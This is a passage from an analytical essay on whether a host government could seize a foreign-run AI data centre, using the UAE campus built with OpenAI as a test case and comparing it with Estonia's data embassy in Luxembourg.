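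Iran could bomb a seized site as easily as a joint one, so seizure would not make the chips any safer. Only the weights can be copied to a safer place, which is another reason to copy them early. The AWS losses also give OpenAI a strong reason to keep its weights in more than one country, and if it does, the UAE cannot deprive it of the model by seizing the site.

Spreading the sites around the UAE would not protect the partners from the host, because one government would still control every site. Bunkers might even help a host that seized the facility, because a threat to destroy it would be weaker if the chips were inside a mountain.

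### Why the case is an imperfect test

The campus is a commercial project. The UAE has no vote on how OpenAI trains or deploys its models and owns no share of the weights, whereas a founder in MacAskill's plan would have a vote and a share. A state-backed Emirati company leads the construction, so Emiratis already hold much of what soldiers could capture. OpenAI also has data centres in the United States, which had about three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI computing power in 2025. A takeover would therefore not give Abu Dhabi the only copy of a leading model, which is the case where a host state gains most from seizure.

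The lack of a takeover so far is also weak evidence, since the first phase was still unfinished in October 2026 and a host may wait until a site is built before seizing it.

Estonia's arrangement with Luxembourg is closer to a treaty project in one respect. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of its core government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that local officials may not enter without Estonian approval. Luxembourg has kept its promise without the incentive of a chip supply or a foreign air base. But it has little use for Estonia's land register, while a state hosting a frontier model under the same terms would want the model it was protecting.
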